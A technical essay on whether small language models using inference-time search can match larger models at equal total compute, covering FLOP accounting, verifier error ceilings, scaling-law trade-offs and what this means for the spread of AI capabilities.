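# Small models with heavy inference-time search against larger models at equal compute, and the consequences for the spread of AI capabilities

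## The question, and what counts as total compute

A large language model is a neural network that writes text piece by piece, and there are two broad ways to get a better answer from one. A developer can train a larger model, which takes a lot of computation once and a little more each time someone uses it. Or someone can have a smaller model do more computation on each question, for example by reasoning at greater length or by trying the problem a hundred times and keeping the best attempt. Small models used this way sometimes match larger models that answer once. But a hundred attempts take a hundred times as much computation as one, and the same computation might have produced several answers from the larger model. The question is when, if ever, a small model still matches a larger one when both use the same total amount of computation.

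The answer affects who has access to AI capabilities. Frontier training runs need so many resources that they mostly happen inside a few companies, as Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. Those companies largely decide who gets any capability that exists only in the largest models. But if a modest model with heavy search can do the same job, the capability is also available to anyone who has that model and can rent some hardware.

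Capability diffusion is the spread of an AI capability from its first developers to other actors. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes it to an access effect, in which cheaper hardware and better algorithms reduce the investment needed to train a model to a given performance, so more actors can afford it. The paper also describes a performance effect, in which the same improvements let the biggest spenders reach higher performance and keep their lead. Its formal model covers actors who train models for themselves. Capabilities can also spread through heavy search on a finished model, which Goemans and colleagues think narrows, "within limits", the gap between proprietary models and open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Most of the dispute is about where those limits lie.

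Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, pointed out that someone with a frontier model can also use search and, for some tasks, get results like those of a model larger than any in existence. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences of inference scaling depend on whether the extra compute is used to serve outside users or to run a more complex training programme inside the lab.

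### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A model's size is its number of parameters, written N, which are the weights that training adjusts. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Researchers count compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition.

Two rules of thumb from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) cover most of the accounting. Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token, and training it on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP. The 2N comes from the forward pass, which multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, making two operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on an open-weight coding model, explains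 that this pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because it has to compute gradients for both the weights and the inputs. The backward pass therefore adds about 4N FLOP per token, bringing the training total to about 6N per token.

Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind described in 2022, has 70 billion parameters. At the customary 20 training tokens per parameter, training it on 1.4 trillion tokens would take roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Generating a 1,000-token answer takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the training run uses as much compute as about four billion such answers. A person with one question and a company with a billion users can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a small model with heavy search uses less total compute than a larger model.

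These rules leave out the compute used by attention, the operation in which a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, compares each token with the tokens before it. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues dropped the term because their texts ran to only 1,024 tokens. In their standard model shape, the ratio of attention compute to 2N is the text length divided by twelve times the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside it. For a width of 4,096, attention compute equals 2N once the text reaches about 49,000 tokens. When a model makes many short attempts at a problem, each attempt stays far below that length. A reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, may not, and 2N then underestimates the compute it uses. For a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some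 of its parameters for each token, N has to be the number of active parameters.

### Search and verifiers

Inference means running a trained model. Inference-time search uses extra inference compute on one problem to sample, revise or explore several solutions and select among them. Many papers call this test-time scaling. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from test-time learning by what remains afterwards. In scaling, the system does more search, verification or tool use, but the model is typically unchanged once the task is done.

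In parallel search, the model writes many independent solutions, such as 64, and a selection method picks one. That method can be as simple as a majority vote over the final answers. In sequential search, the model reads its earlier attempts and revises them. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective Than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares parallel sampling to a global search, since separate attempts may take quite different approaches, and revision to local repair of an answer that is already roughly on track. A system can easily combine the two by running several chains of revisions in parallel, taking the best answer from each chain, and then choosing the best of those.

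A verifier is whatever judges the candidates. For code it can be a test suite, and for formal mathematics a proof checker. Where no mechanical check exists, it is usually another trained model. The simplest use of a verifier is best-of-N sampling, which generates N complete solutions, scores them all and keeps the top one (this N counts samples, not parameters). A process reward model scores each step rather than the whole solution, so the search can drop a bad approach partway through. Beam search does this by generating several candidate next steps, keeping the few with the best scores and continuing from there. Lookahead search generates some further steps from each candidate before judging it. Looking three steps ahead makes the search use four times as much compute.

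None of this settles whether to prefer the small model. A smaller model uses less compute per attempt, but each attempt is also weaker. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that the gain from repetition depends highly nonlinearly on how good each attempt is. Comparing the models therefore requires a compute budget, and the literature is confusing on this point.

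### Three budgets

"Equal compute" has at least three meanings. Two studies can have identical measurements and still disagree because they chose different ones.

The narrowest is inference compute per question: fix an allowance for one problem, leave training out of it, and let each model use the allowance as best it can. Roberts and colleagues equalise inference in this way. With C FLOP to spend and 2N FLOP per pass, a model gets C/2N samples. In one comparison they set C at 140 billion FLOP for each token served, the cost of a single pass through a 70-billion-parameter model. The same allowance buys ten passes from a model of 7 billion parameters, or a hundred from one of 0.7 billion. The small model's extra attempts are simply the ratio of the sizes. (They cap training compute as well, but separately, so a model cannot convert what it saves in training into more samples.)

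For a developer deciding what to train, total compute is training plus lifetime inference, 6ND + 2NT, where T counts every input and output token over all the requests the model will ever receive. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) looks for the model that minimises this sum at a given quality. In its worked example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects 2 trillion tokens of demand. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data instead saves 17% of the total compute. The saving comes from using less compute for each single answer, and the example involves no search. The method also assumes that the developer can estimate T before training begins, as the paper openly states, which may be hard for a new product.

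Villalobos and Atkinson warn against confusing the compute for one run of a model with the total for all its runs over its lifetime. A single run uses roughly the square root of the training compute, though this varies widely, while the lifetime total often greatly exceeds training. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or some 36 trillion a year. Training a model takes roughly 10 trillion tokens, each requiring about three times as much compute as a generated token, so a year of inference and a training run use about the same amount of compute. The figure is old and comes from a public remark rather than an audited count, but it gives a real value for T in the formula.

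The last budget is the user's, which can be very different from the developer's. Pilz and colleagues describe two ways for actors with little compute to get access to a model they could never have trained. One is an application programming interface (API), through which the developer runs the model, charges for it and keeps some control over how people use it. The other is a release of the parameters, such as Meta's release of Llama 2 in July 2023, after which the developer can no longer charge for use or impose rules on it. Somebody who downloads a model spends no compute on training it, because the developer has already spent the 6ND. The user still needs compute to run the model, and heavy sampling and long reasoning sometimes use as much as a small training run, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI at the point of use.

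### The break-even multiplier

The lifetime budget allows an exact statement of how much search the small model can afford. Take a small model with N parameters and a large one with M times as many, and suppose the developer trains both on the same D tokens. Let T be the lifetime inference tokens if the model answers each question once. The large model, answering once, costs 6MND to train and 2MNT to run. The small model costs 6ND to train, and if it spends k times its normal inference compute, it costs 2kNT to run. Set the totals equal:

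6MND + 2MNT = 6ND + 2kNT

Divide through by 2NT and rearrange:

k = M + 3(M − 1) × D/T

The first M appears because each pass through the small model uses 1/M as much compute. The rest is the training compute saved by using the smaller model, spread over all the questions it will ever answer. The formula depends only on the ratio of the model sizes and the ratio of training tokens to inference tokens, not on the absolute size of either model.

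For a large model ten times the size of the small one, M = 10, the allowance looks like this:

| Lifetime inference tokens compared with training tokens | k, the small model's multiple of its normal inference compute | Training as a share of the large model's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,710 | 99.7% |
| 10% | 280 | 97% |
| Equal | 37 | 75% |
| 10 times | 12.7 | 23% |
| 100 times | 10.3 | 3% |

In the row for equal tokens, measured in units of ND, the large model takes 60 to train and 20 to run, for a total of 80. The small model takes 6 to train, which leaves 74, enough for 37 normal runs at 2 each. With Epoch AI's numbers for OpenAI, k would be 17.5 after one year of service and a little under 14 after two.

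Suppose a small model needs 100 attempts to match one answer from a model 10 times larger. Which model uses less total compute depends on how much inference the developer expects over the model's lifetime. If inference tokens will equal 1% of training tokens, the small model can make 2,710 attempts per answer before it uses as much total compute as the large one, so it is easily the better choice. If the two token counts will be equal, it can make only 37, and the large model is better. The break-even point is where lifetime inference reaches 30% of the training tokens. Snell and colleagues use this kind of accounting to compare a small model with search against one about 14 times larger, so they report their results at three ratios of inference to training tokens. They suggest that low ratios fit a project that uses a model to generate data for improving itself, and that high ratios fit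 a large commercial service.

The 2,710 at the top of that table applies to a developer who has yet to train either model and does not expect to use it much, not to a small actor who downloads a finished model. The small actor has no training compute to save, so if the large model can also be downloaded, k falls to M, or ten attempts. If the large model can't be downloaded, equal compute is no longer the constraint. The comparison then depends on whether the user can pay for a hundred attempts, or ten thousand, and whether some company will sell answers from the large model for less.

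The value of k also depends on the assumption of equal training data. If the developer trains the small model on ten times as many tokens (overtraining, which many developers now do to make models cheap to run), both models have taken the same training compute, and k is again only 10.

### Who else may search, and who pays the verifier

The formula lets the small model search but gives the large model only one attempt. This is a convenient baseline, but it poorly describes how the owner of a large model would use it. If the large model makes j attempts, the small model can make k = jM + 3(M − 1) × D/T attempts for the same total compute. With M = 10, equal tokens and four attempts for the large model, the small model can make 67. Each further attempt by the large model allows the small model ten more, while the 27 attempts it gains from using less training compute stay fixed. A fair test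 therefore compares the best that each model can do at the same total compute, over a range of totals. Snell and colleagues do not do this, because their larger model answers once, without search.

The total should also include the verifier's compute. A trained verifier about the same size as the model writing the answers roughly doubles the compute per token. Snell and colleagues therefore count 4N per inference token instead of 2N, which changes the formula to k = M + 1.5(M − 1) × D/T. At M = 10 with equal tokens, the allowance drops from 37 to 23.5. This still favors the small model, because it also applies the doubled rate to the large model's single answers, which need no verifier. If the verifier is counted only for the small model, the allowance is exactly half the original, or 18.5. In heavy commercial use, it drops from 10.3 under the plain formula to about 5. Test suites and proof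 checkers use much less compute, which is one reason Villalobos and Atkinson expect the largest exchanges of training for inference compute only in tasks where solutions take little compute to verify.

Compute totals can also omit smaller items. To choose the right kind of search for each question, Snell and colleagues first estimate how hard the question is from 2,048 sampled answers. They say that they don't count this compute. At M = 10 with equal tokens, the allowance is 37 attempts, so a user who estimated difficulty this way would use about 55 times the allowance before starting on the problem.

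## Why repeated attempts help, and when they stop helping

Repeated attempts help a small model only if at least one of them is right and the user has some way of finding it. More attempts make a right answer more likely, but they do much less to help the user find it.

### Coverage and the spread of difficulty

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

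pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model's coverage is its chance of solving a problem in at least one of its attempts, averaged over a set of problems. A small model with a success rate of p = 0.1 per attempt on every problem reaches 65% coverage in ten attempts. A model ten times larger with p = 0.5 uses the same inference compute on a single attempt and reaches 50%. With twice the compute for both, the small model's coverage is still higher, at 88% after twenty attempts against 75% after two.

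A model M times smaller can make M attempts at a problem with the compute a larger model uses for one. The small model is more likely to solve the problem at least once when (1 − p_small)^M < 1 − p_large, where p_small and p_large are the models' success rates per attempt on that problem. With M = 10 and a large model that succeeds half the time, the small model needs a success rate of only 6.7%. When both success rates are low, the condition is approximately p_small > p_large/M, so a model ten times smaller can have a success rate almost ten times lower and still be more likely to solve the problem. If the small model's success rate is zero, more attempts don't help.

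Now suppose the small model has p = 0.2 on half the problems and p = 0 on the rest. It still averages 10% on one attempt, but its coverage at ten attempts falls to 45%, so the large model wins. More attempts can never raise the small model's coverage above 50%. Average accuracy therefore isn't enough to determine which model does better. The table below gives coverage for four small models that all solve 10% of problems on a single attempt.

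| How p varies across problems | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on every problem | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| Beta(0.5, 4.5) | 10% | 45% | 80% | 93% |
| 0.2 on half, 0 on half | 10% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The Beta distribution covers values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β, with a mean of α/(α + β). For a given mean, a smaller α puts more problems close to zero. If p follows a Beta distribution, the share of unsolved problems eventually falls in proportion to k^−α, a power law. For Beta(1, 9) that share is exactly 9/(9 + k), so once k is large, halving the failures takes about twice as many attempts. With α = 0.5 it takes four times as many. When every problem has p = 0.1, seven more attempts are enough to halve the failures. The last two rows of the table look the same at ten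 attempts and very different at a thousand, so a short test can't distinguish a model that needs many attempts from one that will never succeed.

Experiments with repeated sampling had found power laws of this kind, which was odd because the failure rate on any single problem should fall exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed that both patterns hold at once. When Pythia, a family of small open models, was tested on 128 competition mathematics problems, the failure rate on each problem did fall exponentially. The average falls more slowly because a few problems with tiny success rates come to make up nearly all the remaining failures. The paper also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of p, the success rate on a single attempt, behaves like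 p^(b−1) near zero. The long-run return on extra attempts therefore depends only on the hardest problems.

Differences in difficulty between problems greatly reduce the benefit of repeated attempts in practice. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard for it, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used the model's actual success rates and calculated 61%. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second small model helps little, since it mostly fails on the same ones. If the failures of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B were independent, mixing the two would add about 5 percentage points, but Iyengar measured a gain of 1.6.

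### What a majority vote converges to

Coverage counts a problem as solved if a correct answer is somewhere in the pile, but a user needs one answer. The cheapest way to choose is a majority vote. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, proved that this runs into a limit that the model's own answer distribution fixes. As the number of samples grows, accuracy on m problems converges to

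(1/m) Σᵢ I(yᵢ = argmax_y P(y | xᵢ)), where P(y | x) = Σᵣ π(r, y | x)

Here xᵢ is a problem and yᵢ is its correct answer. The model writes reasoning r and then answer y with probability π(r, y | x), and summing over all r gives the total probability of y. I is 1 if the equality holds and 0 otherwise. With unlimited samples, the vote is right exactly when the correct answer is the model's single most probable answer.

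Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 30% of the time. If the rest of its answers are scattered over many different mistakes, voting eventually gets the problem right every time. But if it makes one particular mistake 40% of the time, voting eventually gets the problem wrong every time, even though coverage approaches 100%. Expected accuracy approaches its limit exponentially fast as votes are added, so a very large vote adds little.

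According to Iyengar, the accuracy of voting over samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH stays near 43%, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, climbs to 98%. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, small models beat larger ones when compute was low but fell behind once their accuracy levelled off.

A weighted vote multiplies each solution's probability by a trained verifier's score. Its accuracy has a limit of the same form, with π(r, y | x) replaced by π(r, y | x) times the score. This limit is higher if the scores favour correct solutions on average, but accuracy still levels off. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that a user needs a strong verifier to recover correct answers that the model rarely gives.

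### The ceiling from false acceptances

Real verifiers make mistakes too. Suppose a verifier accepts a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, and the user submits the first answer it accepts. On each attempt the model produces a correct answer that passes with probability τp, and a wrong answer that passes with probability f(1 − p). The chance that an accepted answer is correct is therefore

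τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this expression. More attempts make the verifier more likely to accept something, but they don't improve the quality of what it accepts.

If a verifier never rejects a correct answer and accepts 10% of wrong ones, an answer it accepts from the small model (p = 0.1) is correct with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.09), or 53%. For the large model (p = 0.5), the probability is 91%. The results differ because the verifier multiplies each model's odds of being right by the same factor, τ/f, which is ten here, and the small model starts from odds of 1 to 9 while the large one starts from even odds. For the small model to reach 91%, the verifier would have to accept only 1.1% of wrong answers.

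Iyengar calculates the chance of submitting a correct answer within k attempts as the ceiling times 1 − (1 − s)^k, where s is the chance that the verifier accepts any given attempt. With a 10% false-acceptance rate, the small model submits a correct answer 52% of the time after twenty attempts, while the large model does so 73% of the time after two attempts, which use the same inference compute. With a perfect verifier, the small model was ahead by 88% to 75%.

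False rejections are usually less of a problem because the user can generate more answers, but this fully compensates for them only when f is zero. If the verifier in the example also rejected half of all correct answers, the small model's ceiling would drop from 53% to 36%.

### Evidence from unit tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024; first circulated as *Inference Scaling fLaws*) looked for this ceiling in code, using HumanEval+ and MBPP+. These are sets of short Python exercises from older benchmarks, with many more tests added. The original tests served as the verifier, and the extended tests determined whether a solution was correct. Each model generated at least 200 solutions per problem on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

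Wrong solutions often passed the original tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ exercises in the analysis, fewer than 90% of the solutions that passed these tests were correct. One exercise was to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model's function also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

A larger share of the weaker models' passing solutions was wrong. For some models, solutions that passed the tests were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. Those models can't match GPT-4o by resampling, however much compute they use.

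Stroebl and colleagues then gave one point for a correct solution and subtracted a set number of points for a wrong solution that passed, without counting compute against the score. When the penalty was four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B shows why the best number of attempts is so low. About 58% of problems are easy, with an 87% chance that any attempt is correct, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests pass every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. Among problems whose first two attempts were rejected, 97% are hard. A third attempt on a hard problem has a 13% chance of producing a correct solution and a 22% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. If accepting a wrong solution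 does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts.

This downturn occurs only if a wrong answer is penalized more than no answer. Otherwise, the curve levels off with extra attempts but never falls. The optimal number of attempts also varied a lot between models at low penalties, for reasons the paper could not identify. The exercises are short and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so I put less weight on the particular numbers than on the algebra, which applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

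Iyengar later reanalysed the same HumanEval data for 17 models and measured how often a wrong solution passes. The rate rose steeply with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's rare mistakes are nearly correct. The example above, which used 10% for both models, is therefore biased against the small one. With rates of 1.5% for the small model and 31% for the large one, the small model's ceiling would be 88% and the large model's 76%, reversing their order. The order did not reverse in the data of Stroebl and colleagues, because weak models wrote so many more wrong solutions that a larger share of their passing solutions was still wrong. But comparing two models requires measuring the verifier's error rate separately for each.

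Language models used as verifiers can be much worse than tests. Iyengar examined eight such judges on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. At those rates, if a model has p = 0.1, only 17% of its accepted answers would be right. Taking the majority of nine calls didn't help, as it accepted 53% of wrong answers. The judges tend to make the same mistakes, and a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls did help, adding 4.8 percentage points when the model made 64 attempts.

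Combining different kinds of verifier looks more promising. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) introduced Weaver, which learns how much weight to give each of many weak verifiers, and reported that it let smaller models match larger ones. When Iyengar submitted the answer with the highest Weaver score, accuracy on MATH-500 reached 86% to 93%, against about 81% with the judges. On GPQA the same method scored only 43%, worse than a single call to a judge, so a selection method that works on one kind of question may not work on another.

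### More attempts or more training

Two recent papers study the choice between training and sampling in models simple enough to solve exactly. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) assumes a perfect verifier and a linear predictor. In its model, some problems are intrinsically hard, and others are hard only because the predictor hasn't learned enough. After k attempts, the failure rate falls roughly as k^−b, where b is the smaller of two numbers. The first depends on how many problems are intrinsically hard, and training can't change it. The second rises as training reduces the predictor's error.

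While the predictor is undertrained, more training makes extra attempts more effective. Making ten times as many attempts cuts failures by a factor of about three if b is 0.5, and by a factor of ten if training raises b to 1. Levi concludes that a developer should train until b stops rising and then put compute into more attempts. In a small test, he trained the language model Flan-T5-small on between 10 and 6,309 worked solutions that a larger model had written for school mathematics problems. The benefit of extra attempts grew with the amount of training data and then levelled off, as the theory predicts.

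Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, do not assume a perfect verifier. Their predictor draws k candidate numbers, and a judge scores each by its distance from the judge's estimate of the right value. If that estimate is exactly right and the system always picks the candidate with the best score, the squared error falls as 1/k², so doubling the attempts cuts it to a quarter. When training data are already plentiful and the predictor's initial assumptions are broad enough, doubling the data reduces the error far less, and sampling is the better use of compute.

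Harder tasks weaken this advantage. In their model, a harder task has noisier data, which raises the return on additional training data while the return on attempts keeps the same exponent. More data can even help more than additional attempts, as it did in one of their examples where the judge was exactly right but the system selected only loosely by score. If the judge is inaccurate enough, the error falls and then rises as attempts increase, so there is a best number of attempts even when compute is not a constraint.

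The paper found similar behaviour in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school mathematics. Accuracy peaked at a finite number of attempts when a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model was the judge, but the error kept falling almost steadily with a process reward model trained for mathematics. The paper describes these tests as qualitative support for the theory.

Neither theory includes model size, so both are of limited use for comparing small models with large ones. They apply most directly to a developer deciding whether to overtrain a small model or let it make more attempts. Levi notes that the point where b levels off may depend on the architecture, and that a stronger model may make the task easier. If b levels off at a higher value for larger models, their advantage grows as both models make more attempts, and heavy search would eventually favour the large model.

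### How cheaply an answer can be checked

Formal proof is the best case for a small model. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so f is zero, the ceiling is 100%, and only coverage matters. This case is also rare. Stroebl and colleagues surveyed 20 papers on verification and found eight that used a verifier with no false acceptances. All eight used proof checkers for mathematics. Even a proof checker certifies only a proof of the formal statement it receives. If someone has translated the original problem badly into that statement, the small model may prove the wrong thing.

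With code, the result depends on the tests. In the data that Iyengar analysed, the public tests for CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, rarely accept a wrong program. The main obstacle was coverage, since none of the models ever solved most of the problems. Larger projects are harder to test well. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which had coding agents rebuild old software, found 28 defects in its own verifier. Of these, 24 made it reject correct work and two made it accept incorrect work. The second kind is more worrying for heavy search, because extra attempts give a model more chances to produce incorrect work that passes. Stroebl and colleagues also had tests that people had written in advance. A user with a new problem often has no tests, and tests that a model writes may have gaps.

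In open-ended work, the verifier is usually another model, so judging answers uses compute that could have gone to generating more of them. If judging an answer once takes as much compute as generating one, the compute for 100 answers is enough to generate 50 and judge each once, or to generate ten and judge each nine times. If the answers were code that could be checked by running tests, nearly all the compute could go to generating them. A user who has only small models must also use a small model as the judge. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, chose among candidate solutions to programming problems. Its accuracy levelled off regardless of the number of candidates, and using more compute for selection helped little. On problems from a student mathematics competition, a large gap remained between its choices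 and the best candidates available.

Better judging can narrow that gap. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scores, repeated evaluation and separate criteria all improve the choice among long attempts at tasks such as coding, robotics and medical decisions. Open-ended tasks also differ in how easily their answers can be checked. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) classifies engineering design as checkable by a solver, while answers to health questions need a judgement about meaning. A small model with heavy search therefore has a better chance of matching a large one at designing a part than at advising a patient, even if its first attempts at both are equally weak.

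## Scaling laws for dividing compute between training and inference

A developer who can pay for either more training or more search needs to know the exchange rate between them, meaning how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of extra inference compute replace one order of magnitude of training compute at equal performance. Researchers estimate this rate with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to results from many trained models. The formulas predict performance from quantities such as model size, training data and compute. A law that fully covered both training and search would give the developer the best split before any training began, but each published law covers only part of the problem.

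### An exchange rate for a board game

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade-off between training and inference compute in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a rhombic board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning a game through self-play, in which a tree search improves on the network's choice of move by looking ahead. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He rated them with Elo, the system used in chess, and set perfect play at zero.

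During training, every network searched 64 nodes (roughly, 64 positions) per move. Jones then took networks trained on the 9 × 9 board and had them play with searches of between 1 and 512 nodes. Each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a fifteenfold increase in search, until the search was down to a single node and there was nothing left to remove. Since 15 is 10 to the power 1.2, the exchange rate is 1.2, and players of equal strength lie roughly on the curve

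(training compute)^1.2 × (search compute per move) = constant

Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training to improve play by the same amount. He attributes the near-parity to search only having to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the experiment and found that the rate at which search replaces training depends on the player's strength. For weak players, a little more than 1.6 orders of magnitude of search replaced one order of magnitude of training. For strong players, 1.1 orders of magnitude of search replaced 1.6 of training. Larger networks alone stopped helping somewhat short of perfect play, and further improvement required more search. Hex also suits search unusually well, because its rules are fixed and the program can always tell who has won.

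### How far each trade goes

Villalobos and Atkinson did the same for several other techniques. For each, they looked for the span of efficient exchange, the range over which a developer can swap training and inference compute at a marginal rate better than six to one.

| Technique | Where they measured it | Span in training compute | Span in inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | Language models | 1.2 orders of magnitude (16×) | 0.7 (5×) |
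| Tree search | Hex | 1.6 (40×) | 1.6 (40×) |
| Pruning | Image models | About 1 (10×) | About 1 (10×) |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | Programming problems | 1 (10×) | 1.45 (28×) |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | Programming problems | 3 (1,000×) | 6 (1,000,000×) |

Overtraining and pruning, which removes the least important weights from a trained model, both use extra training to reduce the compute needed for inference. They don't help someone who wants a capability without paying for a large training run. Tree search and repeated sampling instead use extra inference compute to reach a given capability with less training.

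The two sampling rows use data from AlphaCode, DeepMind's model for competitive programming, and differ only in how many solutions the user can check. If the user can check every sample, a problem counts as solved when any of them is correct. If the user can check only ten, a filter picks the ten and at least one has to be correct. The filter is an imperfect verifier, so accuracy levels off, and sampling can replace only a factor of ten in training compute, compared with 1,000 when every sample can be checked.

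The factor of 1,000 is also the least certain number in the table. Villalobos and Atkinson got it by extending their fitted curve to twice the range of the data, and they say they have low confidence in it. They found that coverage for Minerva, Google's mathematics model, levelled off after enough samples, and they suspect AlphaCode's would too.

Gains from different techniques can add up if the techniques work in different ways. In Hex, the combined span of tree search and overtraining was close to the sum of the two. Pruning and overtraining both shrink the model, so doing both probably gains little over doing one. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to save at most two or three orders of magnitude of compute, except on tasks where answers are easy to check. They did not measure chain-of-thought reasoning because in 2023 a model either used it or didn't. Reasoning models have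 since made its length adjustable, and researchers have used released models to estimate its exchange rate between training and inference compute.

### When search uses up the saving

Whether a trade saves compute in total again depends on how many questions the model will answer. The break-even point can be calculated with Villalobos and Atkinson's square-root rule, which says that the compute for one forward pass, which produces one token, is roughly proportional to the square root of training compute. The rule holds because developers have tended to increase model size and training data together. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with N parameters takes 6N × 20N = 120N² FLOP to train and 2N FLOP to produce each token.

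In the most favourable row of the table, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP replaces one trained with 10²⁷ by using a million times more inference compute than the larger model. By the rule, the large model uses about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per token, so the small model with search uses 3 × 10¹⁹ for each token of the final answer. Training the small model instead saves almost the whole 10²⁷ FLOP, but search uses up that saving after about 3 × 10⁷ tokens, or roughly 30,000 questions if each answer has 1,000 tokens.

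A more exact count for a model with 20 tokens per parameter gives a forward pass of only 0.18 times the square root of training compute, which moves the break-even point to about 170,000 questions. Both figures are small. At the 100 billion tokens a day that Sam Altman once claimed for OpenAI, a service would produce 3 × 10⁷ tokens in less than half a minute. For a laboratory with a few hundred hard problems whose answers it can check mechanically, the small model would still use far less compute in total. However, even someone who downloaded the small model for free would need about 3 × 10²² FLOP for each question, or 3% of the compute used to train it.

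### The Chinchilla law and overtraining

The overtraining row of the table comes from the Chinchilla law, which DeepMind's researchers fitted to more than 400 training runs. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from its parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data. The second term is the penalty for a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited data. Sardana and colleagues list the fitted values as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Because the exponents α and β are small, halving either penalty takes a large increase in parameters or data. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives the factor as 2^(1/exponent), which here means 7.7 times the parameters or 12 times the data.

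If training compute, 6ND, is fixed, a larger model has to train on less data. The loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β, where the gain from a slightly larger model equals the harm from slightly less data. Since α and β are close, the best N and D both grow roughly as the square root of compute. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

That number is widely used but uncertain. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites later scrutiny of the fit that puts it closer to 25. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds systematic biases in the most widely used of the original paper's three methods for estimating the law. Rounding the coefficients also affects the result. The rounded values above give about 90 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's own training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

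Overtraining goes past the optimum. Suppose a developer starts there and makes the model s times smaller. To keep the loss unchanged, the developer must multiply the training data by

[(α/β) / (1 + α/β − s^α)]^(1/β)

and training compute rises by that factor divided by s. With the published exponents:

| Model made smaller by | Training data multiplied by | Training compute multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
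| 2× | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 5× | 26 | 5.3 |
| 8× | 810 | 100 |
| More than about 10× | No amount is enough | – |

A model half the size needs only a little more training compute to match the original's loss. If the model is shrunk by more than a factor of about ten, the loss due to its small size alone exceeds the original's entire avoidable loss, so more data can't make up the difference. The formula sets no such limit on search, because it covers only how well a model predicts text in one pass.

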